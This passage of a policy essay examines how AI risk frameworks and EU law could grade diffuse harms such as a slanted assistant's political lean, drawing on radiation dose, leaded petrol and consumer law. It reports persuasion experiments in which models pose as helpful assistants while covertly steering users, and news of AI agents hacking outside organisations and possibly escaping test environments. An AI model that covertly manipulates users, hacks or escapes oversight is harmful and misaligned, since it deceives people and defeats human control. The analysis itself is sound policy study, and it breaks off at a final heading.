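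*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which 8,913 recruits discussed subjects such as nuclear power, self-driving cars and a ban on disposable plastic. Each participant rated a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model that posed as a helpful assistant while steering them away from their first opinion, and then rated the statement again. A conversation counted as a success if the rating moved at all in the intended direction. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded most often, at 63.1%, and Qwen 2.5 72B least often, at 41.1%.

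The laboratory set its yellow line at 60%, which it described as a practical indicator based on its own results. It gave no argument that 60% separates dangerous models from safe ones. For biology, it based its proposed lines partly on how well human experts did on the same tests. It could have done something similar here by having skilled human persuaders talk to some of the participants.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. Someone who goes from 2 to 3 counts as persuaded even though they still firmly disagree. The laboratory described no control group, so some of the movement may come from people who would have answered differently the second time anyway. Qwen 2.5 72B moved 41% of people in the intended direction and about 28% in the opposite direction.

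Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the line with human participants. The laboratory nevertheless placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, based on further tests in which the models tried to persuade another AI model. The AI targets were far easier to persuade, with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeding 93.7% of the time in the version closest to the human experiment. The laboratory concluded that AI models can't stand in directly for people in judging how susceptible people are, which is a good reason not to base the warning for human persuasion on these tests. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the laboratory has since tested ten newer models.

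It set no test for the red line, severe or autonomous mass manipulation, because single conversations can't show whether a model is capable of that. So the only published number is for when to take extra caution, and nobody has set one for when to stop.

### Testing before release

Despite these faults, a test of persuasive power is useful because a developer can run it before releasing a model, in a few weeks and with several hundred volunteers. A model's effect on an actual election can be measured only after the vote, if it can be measured at all.

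The approach also spares the developer some political judgments. Google can test Gemini's ability to persuade people to support more high-speed rail in Britain without deciding whether more rail would be good for the country. It can run the same experiment with Gemini arguing for and against, and measure only how far people's views move.

Grading how strongly a model can sway one person also addresses the danger Mowshowitz raised, that people under the influence of a very persuasive model would see nothing to correct. OpenAI's Critical level described such a model. None of the systems tested so far comes close, but a developer that tested repeatedly would see its models heading that way. This is a strong argument for keeping a high threshold on individual persuasion, whatever else a framework does about smaller effects.

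### A weak influence on everyone

A developer who treats a low score for persuasive power as proof of safety can miss a large aggregate effect. Suppose a campaign's chatbot wins over 30% of the 100,000 voters who talk to it, gaining 30,000 votes. A general assistant with a slight lean wins over only 0.1% of its users, but it has 100 million of them, so it shifts 100,000 votes. A scale of persuasive power would rank the chatbot far above the assistant, although the assistant shifts more than three times as many votes.

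Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. At a tenth of a percentage point, almost any newspaper, search engine or talkative neighbour would qualify. The tests are also far too small to detect an influence of 1 in 1,000, though they are adequate for finding a powerful persuader. With groups of 421 and 189 people, the sizes Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 12 points or more.

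The tests also measure what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal in both of their conversational conditions. An assistant that leans to one side has no such instruction, and the harm depends on how it answers ordinary questions. A mediocre persuader that always leans the same way could decide an election that a brilliant one with no lean might not damage at all. To find such a lean, a developer would have to ask the model thousands of everyday political questions and check whether the answers favour one side, which is a different test from any of those above.

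Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, and give this as one reason for studying small stakes. They also say that their experiments, which involve one person and one model at a time, only partly address manipulation of whole societies.

Under Google's framework, how widely a model will be used matters only once the model has reached one of the framework's levels. A model that reaches none of them counts as an acceptable risk, however many people use it.

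### Persuasion that costs almost nothing

A defender of OpenAI's old levels could object that they were always about mass influence. OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human content it could turn into a commodity. It explained that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes so much work, but that a model could make everything up to its own level "nearly zero-cost" to produce. OpenAI compared Medium to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", so the level meant more than the ability to write one good op-ed.

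This answers part of the objection. Few campaigns could pay canvassers to talk with every voter, but a model at Medium makes those conversations affordable, even though no single one is remarkable. OpenAI's scale also explains why a model that only matches human persuaders could matter, which comparing one message with another does not.

But cheap production is only one way to reach a large audience. OpenAI thought a Low model would have negligible impact because anyone can already publish a weak article for almost nothing, and hardly anyone will read it. An assistant that people consult every day already has a large audience. If 100 million people read its answers before they vote, the impact may not be negligible, regardless of what the answers cost to write and even if they are no more persuasive than a low-quality article.

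OpenAI considered scale when explaining why persuasion mattered, but neither its tests nor its release rule depended on it. The rule allowed the release of models rated Medium, even though OpenAI had described Medium as a cheap workforce that could affect politics. The tests compared the model's arguments with human ones, without estimating how many people would see them or whether they would all push people in the same direction.

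### The verdict on the 100 million voters

An assistant that moves 1 voter in 1,000 from candidate A to candidate B would pass. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, that lean would not raise the model above Medium. Under Google's, the change is systematic but not substantial, and nobody is misusing the model. The assistant could still cross the 60% line in Shanghai's test, which would instruct it to persuade, but its score would reflect its skill in deliberate argument, and a model with the same skill and no lean would get the same score.

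If a campaign takes over the assistant and tells it to win votes for B, the assistant's power to persuade in a direct conversation matters a great deal, and testing that power before release could have warned the developer. In the original example, where the lean is slight and unplanned, the developer could run every test in this approach, report the results honestly, and still release a model that puts B in office.

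## The case for grading total harm across everyone affected

A developer can take reach into account by estimating the harm to everyone a model affects and comparing the total with a severity floor. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

total harm = people reached × effect per person × how bad the effect is × how long it lasts

Suppose an assistant talks 1 user in 1,000 into an insurance policy that costs $500 a year too much, and those users keep the policy for four years. The total loss is $400 million with 200 million users and $1.4 billion with 700 million. The larger loss is above the billion-dollar threshold in the California and New York laws, though a clause limited to single incidents would still exclude it.

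A threshold on total harm would treat developers differently according to their size. A start-up with 100,000 users could release a model that a company with 700 million could not. The large company would also have to repeat the calculation as its audience grew, because a model that passed at launch could fail a year later without having changed. If ten assistants had the same fault, each might stay below the threshold while together they exceeded it, so a regulator would need to add up their totals.

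None of the safety frameworks described so far adds up small harms across everyone affected, but regulators and researchers in other fields have done so for decades and have learned where such sums go wrong.

### Radiation and collective dose

Heavy doses of radiation injure tissue directly. At low doses the main danger is cancer years later, and because cancer is common anyway, researchers can't pick out the few extra cases. The ICRP, whose advice underlies nearly all national radiation rules, therefore relies on an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* assumes that at low doses, below about 100 millisieverts, each extra unit of dose adds the same amount to a person's risk of cancer, and that no dose is too small to add some risk. (The sievert is a unit of dose that allows for the type of radiation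 and the organs it reaches.)

If the model is right, regulators can add up the doses different people receive. The sum, called the collective dose, is measured in person-sieverts. Ten person-sieverts should cause the same number of cancers whether 1,000 people share them or a million do. The ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert.

Suppose a billion people each receive 10 microsieverts of radiation in a year, the dose the International Atomic Energy Agency uses as its criterion for exempting a source from regulation. At a fatal risk of 5% per sievert, each person's chance of dying from that dose is 1 in 2 million. But the collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts, which comes to 500 deaths. If the exposure continued for ten years, the total would be 5,000, which meets the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

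The ICRP wrote that computing cancer deaths from trivial exposures to large populations, as this calculation does, "is not reasonable and should be avoided". It considers the linear model plausible and prudent, but doubts that evidence will ever clearly confirm it. The 5% figure also depends on judgement. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, and the ICRP halves the risk to allow for doses that are lower and received more slowly. An American committee preferred to divide by 1.5, which would raise the estimate for solid cancers by a third. The French academies argued in a report that there is a practical threshold below which radiation does not cause cancer, in which case the 500 deaths could be zero.

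The UN's scientific committee on radiation similarly does not recommend estimating health effects by multiplying doses at or below natural background levels by large numbers of people, according to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*.

The ICRP still uses collective dose to compare ways of doing a job. If one method of repairing a reactor gives 20 workers 5 millisieverts each and another gives 100 workers 2 millisieverts each, the collective doses are 0.1 and 0.2 person-sieverts, and the first method is better. The comparison holds even if the estimated risk per sievert is wrong, because the error would affect both methods equally. An AI developer could similarly compare two versions of an assistant and choose the one with less political lean, without estimating how many votes either would change. But this comparison can't establish whether the better version is safe enough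 to release, which is the purpose of a threshold.

When the ICRP does add up doses, it asks that the dose range and time period be stated and that widely differing doses be grouped separately. It also advises that if the collective dose is small enough, the most likely number of extra cases is zero. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the cut-off is 20 person-sieverts, so this rule would not reduce the 500 deaths to zero.

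In 2006, NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, accused the ICRP of hypocrisy for claiming to know too little about low doses to estimate cancers, yet enough to recommend a level below which regulators need not act. The criticism has some force, because a regulator who assumes there are no deaths when nobody has calculated the number is also relying on an assumption that nobody can check.

The dispute continues. Besides meeting legal dose limits, American nuclear operators have to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, a rule based on the linear model. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reported in July that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed dropping this rule. The proposed change followed a push by President Trump, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

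### Leaded petrol and the prevention paradox

In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Take a city of a million people in which 50,000 have a 4% chance of a heart attack and the other 950,000 have a 0.5% chance. The high-risk group will have 2,000 heart attacks and everyone else 4,750. Doctors who treat only the high-risk group will miss 70% of the cases. To prevent those, the city has to lower everyone's risk slightly, for example by getting people to eat less salt. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person who takes part.

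The same problem arises with chemicals that affect children's brains. Holtcamp (2012) observed in *Brain Tax* that researchers often call the effect on a child's IQ "clinically insignificant". But a mild effect on very many children can be a substantial burden for the population.

Lead is the best-documented case. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points each. They started with blood tests from 11,616 young children, taken between 1976 and 2016, and used petrol consumption to estimate lead levels for earlier years. They then sorted the population into seven bands by childhood lead level, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research had associated with that level, and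 added up the results. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and was used in the United States for more than 75 years, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024). One reason it lasted so long was that doctors knew lead poisoning as an acute illness. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, they associated it with children who had swallowed old paint and had at least 60 to 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. When leaded petrol use peaked, the average American had roughly 10 to 18 micrograms, judging by figures from McFarland and colleagues. In the early 1970s, many public health experts doubted that petrol was worth regulating, and some feared that a campaign against it would divert attention and money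 from paint. People who want safety frameworks to concentrate on discrete disasters make much the same argument today, and in the case of lead it was a serious mistake.

The total for lead is more reliable than the one for radiation because researchers had measured the effect of low exposure. McFarland and colleagues drew on pooled studies of children from several countries, which found that the first units of lead did the most damage. Extrapolating in a straight line from heavily poisoned children would therefore have underestimated the loss. The published total of 824,097,690 IQ points is still less exact than it looks, because the lead levels before 1976 are estimates. It also includes lead from paint and pipes, though petrol was the main source from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

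Lead also has clear values for the last two terms in the formula. The damage appears to last a lifetime. In the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Lead exposure last century shrank IQ scores half Americans* (2022), Aaron Reuben, one of the researchers, contrasted it with a shoulder injury that heals. Because IQ predicts earnings, economists can convert lost IQ points into lost wages. Earlier studies, using smaller estimates of the IQ loss, put the cost to the US economy at $165 billion to $319 billion. So the harm from lead would meet OpenAI's floor of hundreds of billions of dollars, though there was no single incident and the average person lost less than three IQ points.

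Lead is the best evidence for grading total harm. A rule that covered only serious injuries to individuals, or only single incidents, would have missed most of the damage. But researchers could add up the damage only once they knew how much lead people had absorbed and what each amount did to them. Holtcamp reports that when a researcher set out to rank environmental chemicals by their effect on American children's IQ, the necessary data existed for only three.

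### Small losses in consumer law

American consumer law already takes small losses to many people seriously. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ban business practices it finds unfair. In a policy statement, the FTC (1980) explained that an injury must be substantial to count, and that it can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". A company that wrongly takes $5 from each of ten million customers can't defend itself by arguing that nobody lost more than $5.

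The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it. When the FTC weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and reduced incentives to innovate. Congress wrote these principles into federal law in 1994, and the FTC describes the result as a cost-benefit test.

A slanted assistant might well meet the avoidability test, since users can't easily avoid a lean they don't notice. The test for substantial injury is harder to meet. The FTC said that such injury usually involves money, and sometimes health or safety, but that emotional and "more subjective types of harm" would not ordinarily be enough. It would not ban an advertisement merely for offending some viewers' social beliefs. The insurance example easily meets this standard, but it is hard to see how a changed political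 opinion would.

The FTC also has an advantage over a developer deciding whether to release a model. It can usually wait until customers have lost money and then examine bills and refunds, while the developer has to forecast the loss.

### Rare crises among hundreds of millions of users

For injuries that are grave but rare, two AI companies have published figures that help show how many users might be at risk.

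OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI did not convert the rates into numbers of people, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two, using a total of 800 million weekly users.

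Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Another AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to "disempower" the user, meaning to lead them to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions they might regret. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot. This usually happened because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and only rarely because it made something up. To show what their rates might mean at scale, they applied two of them to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The table does the same for two more of their rates and applies OpenAI's rates to 800 million users.

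| What the companies looked for | Rate | Number at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Severe vulnerability in the user (Anthropic) | About 1 in 300 conversations | 300,000 conversations a day |
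| Severe potential to distort reality (Anthropic) | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief (Anthropic) | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |
| Signs that a user regretted an action guided by Claude (Anthropic) | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 conversations a day |

These numbers don't count the people an assistant has harmed. Some of ChatGPT's users would be suicidal or psychotic even if it did not exist, so to measure its effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Sharma and colleagues say their last two rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But a user who adopts a conspiracy theory while talking to Claude might have adopted it anyway.

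The rates are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged only 1 user in 2,000 would flag 400,000 people, which is most of the 560,000 in the first row. In the Anthropic study, the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that a human rated moderate and the model rated severe would still count towards that 95%.

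A developer needs to know the effect per person to turn any of these counts into total harm. If ChatGPT's replies led to one additional death each week for every 100,000 people in the suicidal group, they would cause about 600 deaths a year. At one in 10,000, they would cause about 6,000, enough to reach OpenAI's floor. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, or whether ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes.

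The figures can still help a developer identify groups in which even a small effect would matter a great deal, which is a reason to measure that effect and improve the model's replies in the meantime. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That probably reduced whatever harm there was, even though the number of people in distress stayed the same.

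### Benefits, errors and missing units

The uncertainty about ChatGPT and suicide leads to the broader objection that anyone who adds up harms has to add up benefits too. The FTC counts both, and the ICRP holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm, but OpenAI's severity floor does not subtract benefits. Almost no product with 700 million users would pass a release test based on total harm alone, however much good it did. But if the developer could subtract every benefit, a useful assistant could do enormous harm and still pass.

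A better rule would subtract only the benefits that users would lose if the developer fixed the problem. Users gain little from an assistant's political lean, so its help with homework or tax returns is no reason to keep the lean. That help would matter if the only remedy were to withdraw the assistant. Developers would also need a better measure of benefit than user satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

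A tiny error in the effect per person also becomes a vast error in the total. With 1,000 voters in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.4 percentage points. If the experiment found that an assistant had shifted support towards candidate B by a tenth of a point, then across 100 million voters B might have gained up to 4.5 million votes or lost up to 4.3 million. Larger groups would narrow this range but wouldn't remove a bias in the study. If 1 participant in 1,000 guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, the researchers would report 100,000 switched votes that did not exist.

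A developer could try to get round this by measuring a large effect and scaling it down. If an assistant instructed to argue for B moves people by five points, and its everyday answers are a fiftieth as slanted, the everyday effect should be a tenth of a point. This assumes a linear no-threshold model of opinion, which could be wrong in either direction. Readers may ignore a slant below a certain strength, or they may resist an open argument more than a slant they haven't noticed. Researchers also disagree about whether persuasion effects measured in experiments add up across a whole electorate.

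The lack of a unit for measuring the harm is harder to overcome, because more data would not provide one. Radiation experts count deaths, economists can convert IQ points into wages, and the FTC usually measures harm in money. A changed opinion has no agreed value and may not even be a harm. A voter who switches candidates after hearing accurate arguments has lost nothing, and one who switches because of a slanted answer may still end up with the candidate who suits her better. A campaign's spending per vote doesn't solve the problem, since it measures what a vote is worth to the campaign. Even with an agreed unit, some philosophers would deny that small harms to different people can simply be added together.

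These objections apply more strongly to some diffuse harms than to others. Fraud, bad financial advice and injuries from dangerous replies can be counted in units that nearly everyone accepts, and the main difficulty is measuring what the model contributed. A developer could reasonably set a limit on the total for these harms, give a range rather than a single figure, and update it as the number of users grows, but this approach suits political persuasion much less well.

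### The verdict on the 100 million voters

If the assistant moves 1 in 1,000 of 100 million voters from candidate A to candidate B, it changes 100,000 votes, and the developer has to decide how bad each change is.

If each changed vote counted as $10,000 of harm, the total would be $1 billion, enough to reach the floor in the state laws if they didn't require a single incident. For the total to reach $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's floor, each changed vote would have to count as $2 million. No accepted method exists for choosing between these values or defending any value above zero, and the assistant passes under the existing floors.

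Agreeing on a value would not be enough either, because the formula gives the same total whether or not the changed votes decide the election. Multiplying by duration doesn't help, because B serves a full term even if the voters change their minds back a week after the election. To treat a changed result as worse than an unchanged one, a developer would have to grade the damage to the election itself.

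## The case for grading damage to elections and institutions

People mainly fear that a slanted assistant will decide an election, and adding up small harms misses this. A developer could instead grade that outcome directly, treating the harm as damage to things a whole society shares. Voters may get a president they would not have chosen without the slant. They may stop believing courts, newspapers and health agencies, even when these are right. In the worst case, the public loses its ability to notice and correct its mistakes. A model would count as dangerous if it could plausibly bring about one of these outcomes, even if nobody could identify a person it had hurt.

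### Harm that starts at a tipping point

Collective harm is often out of proportion to the number of people influenced. Take a disease that one patient would pass to 15 others in a population without immunity, which is roughly true of measles. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each patient infects on average

R = 15 × (1 − v)

other people. At 97% immunity, R is 0.45, and each infected traveller who arrives leads to about 1.8 cases, counting the traveller. At 95%, R is 0.75 and the total is 4 cases. At 91%, R is 1.35, so each round of infections is larger than the last and the country has an epidemic.

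Suppose an assistant talks parents out of vaccinating their children. A fall in immunity from 97% to 95% does little damage, but a further fall to 91% lets the disease return. Assigning the same harm to every persuaded parent would therefore overstate the damage at first and badly understate it later.

An election also has a tipping point, but nobody knows how close it is until officials have counted the votes. Before then, a developer can only estimate the chance that a political lean in its model will change the result, which depends on how close the contest is. Nobody has shown that trust in courts or the press has a tipping point. If trust declines in proportion to the number of people misled, adding up the individual harms would work just as well as grading the damage to the institution.

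The case for this view is clearest when a society could lose its ability to correct itself. Suppose a slanted assistant changes the same number of votes in two countries, enough to decide who wins office in each. One of the winning governments holds a fair election four years later and loses. The other takes over the electoral commission and never faces a fair vote again. Counting changed votes would not distinguish the two cases.

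Tipping points also make it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose candidate B needs slightly more than 90,000 switched votes to win, and three companies' assistants each switch 60,000. If any one company had fixed its assistant, the other two would still have switched 120,000 votes, and B would still have won. A regulator who judged the companies one at a time would therefore clear all three.

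### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

Philosophers and AI researchers have made a similar argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve. Writers on the subject usually picture a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his idea of a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the focus on sudden events the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view. In the accumulative view, smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

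*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a loss of resilience in which minor disruptions weaken a society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. For example, a country whose people no longer believe official warnings might fail to contain an epidemic it would once have stopped. A safety framework that assessed each disruption separately against a high severity threshold could let all of them through.

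The main objection to the accumulative view is that societies also recover. Suppose AI does 5 units of damage to public trust each year, and institutions repair a quarter of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 20 units (5 ÷ 0.25), below a catastrophe threshold of, say, 30. But if the damage also weakens those institutions, so that they repair only a tenth each year, the total passes 30 and levels off at 50. The accumulative view therefore depends on whether AI damages a society's means of recovery, and so far it is supported more by scenarios than by measurements.

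*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any hostile AI or single breakthrough. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Each step can be sensible on its own, as when a firm automates because its rivals have.

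Critics can reply that people would see this coming and stop it, since they would still have votes and property and could have AI advisers of their own. But votes and property protect people only to the extent that institutions honour them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to drift.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is doubtful because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, all of which suffer when a society breaks down. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, whose scenario involves mounting disruption, than for Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario allows the economy to thrive while people lose their place in it.

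Neither account gives a developer a number to test a model against. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway to gradual loss of control in which much of the risk management is outside the developer's control and depends on how a society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs. Managing this risk is therefore largely a task for governments.

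### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than California or New York in writing collective harm into law. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computation.

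This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and no financial threshold. It does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and society itself can be the victim.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the Act. The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. According to the Code, abilities of this kind could undermine democratic processes.

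A signatory must estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, though a word such as "moderate" will do in place of a number. It must also set risk tiers, which have to meet three conditions:

- The signatory defines them by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not yet reached.

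If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has dealt with the problem.

The Code describes manipulation as a danger to whole populations but has developers grade it mainly by what a model can do. Signatories may include the number of users in their tiers, but they don't have to. Google's single level for manipulation, which doesn't take reach into account until a model is persuasive enough, seems to meet these conditions. OpenAI has also signed the Code, but its governance framework has no tiers for manipulation. This seems inconsistent with the Code, which allows substitutes for tiers only for risks outside the four it names, which include manipulation.

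An assistant that accidentally favours one candidate fits the Code poorly, because nobody is acting strategically or targeting anyone. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to democratic processes, and the Code treats wide reach and irreversible effects as signs of systemic risk. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and less advanced models can also favour a candidate.

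### "Significant harm" in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, even if the provider did not intend the distortion. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

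The Act sets no figure for significant harm. Recital 29, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law, mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests. In a passage on systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty, it also includes harms "that may be accumulated over time", so a long series of small injuries to the same person can qualify. The recital leaves open whether a court may add up small injuries to millions of people, although Article 5 mentions harm to groups.

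Either way, the ban would probably not cover a slight political lean in an answer. It is hard to argue that an answer appreciably impairs people's judgement if 999 in 1,000 readers vote as they would have anyway.

### Reach as a trigger in the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of how capable or harmless their technology is. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. According to the preamble, they could consider how many people a risk affects and how hard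 the damage would be to reverse.

The duty to assess risks under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers risks from a service's own design as well as from misuse, so an unintended political lean counts. This makes the DSA the existing law closest to the view that developers should grade damage to elections as a harm in itself. The law's weakness is that each company writes its own assessment, and no level of risk is set at which the company must suspend the service.

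On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people using its search function at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. They explain that the new duties apply to that function, so a slanted answer that ChatGPT writes without searching the web may fall outside them.

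### Enforcement by late 2026

OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply with the DSA's stricter rules, so its duty to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections is very new.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first formal requests to developers came on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

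The first big test of these powers concerns discrete incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and that lawyers disputed how far the law reaches. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. Campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

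Rules on manipulation may go unused for longer than rules on hacking, even if the danger is just as great. A regulator can start investigating when a hacked company reports a break-in, but no one is in a position to report a small shift in public opinion.

### The Berkeley thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), proposes thresholds meant to cover cumulative harm. It counts "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among the harms that can make a risk intolerable. The first draft, from November 2024, defined intolerable risks only for malicious use of dangerous capabilities. The researchers widened the definition in February 2025, after consulting outside experts, because they had come to see the cumulative effect of AI in critical fields as the most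 likely source of insidious harm.

They propose thresholds that can detect slow damage from two dangers, discrimination and job losses. For discrimination, they recommend regular audits that compare how a system treats different groups, where a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. They consider job losses intolerable if large groups become impoverished with no means to subsist.

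For misinformation, however, they set the threshold at outputs "causing immediate severe harms that can be further exacerbated by accelerated spread". Their example is false information about vaccines in a pandemic, which harms the people who believe it and then everyone they infect. A gradual loss of trust in the press would not meet this threshold, although they describe it in their case study as a serious harm that may already be under way.

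Raman and colleagues don't directly explain the word "immediate", but their case study suggests several reasons for it. Proving that a model's output caused a social harm is difficult, and many of the harms are intangible and hard to quantify. Journalists, fact-checkers and activists also still protect the public to some extent, though Raman and colleagues call these protections insufficient. They write that misinformation might already be intolerable if judged only by what models can do and what follows. Existing models might then have crossed a cumulative threshold before anyone adopted it. And because misinformation can arise from flaws common to all models, such as making up facts, they doubt that a high score should halt development and prefer limits on sensitive uses such as healthcare.

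Only the point about journalists and fact-checkers is a reason to think the slow harm is smaller than it looks; the others are reasons it is hard to measure or awkward to act on. Raman and colleagues also sketched a threshold for deliberate misuse, under which a risk becomes intolerable once misinformation reaches x% more people and engagement passes y%, but they did not give values for x or y.

### The Breakout Scale

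To measure how far misinformation has spread, Raman and colleagues point to the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to assess covert influence operations. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda, proposed it in a 2020 Brookings paper, *The Breakout Scale*. He based it on things investigators can observe, because they rarely know what a campaign was meant to achieve or whether it changed anyone's mind.

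| Category | What investigators observe |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operation stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

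An investigator can apply the scale quickly and without a control group. Category 6 also comes close to grading damage to institutions, since it depends on what governments and other organisations do. But spread and response are imperfect signs of harm, because a campaign that persuades nobody can still reach the top category if a government passes a law against it.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) finds that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits with other kinds. For example, a leaning assistant can influence 100 million people in private conversations that none of them shares, so investigators have no posts to trace from one community to another. The assistant would rank in Category 2 at most, for reaching many communities on one platform. The scale also can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because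 it grades influence that has already spread.

### The verdict on the 100 million voters
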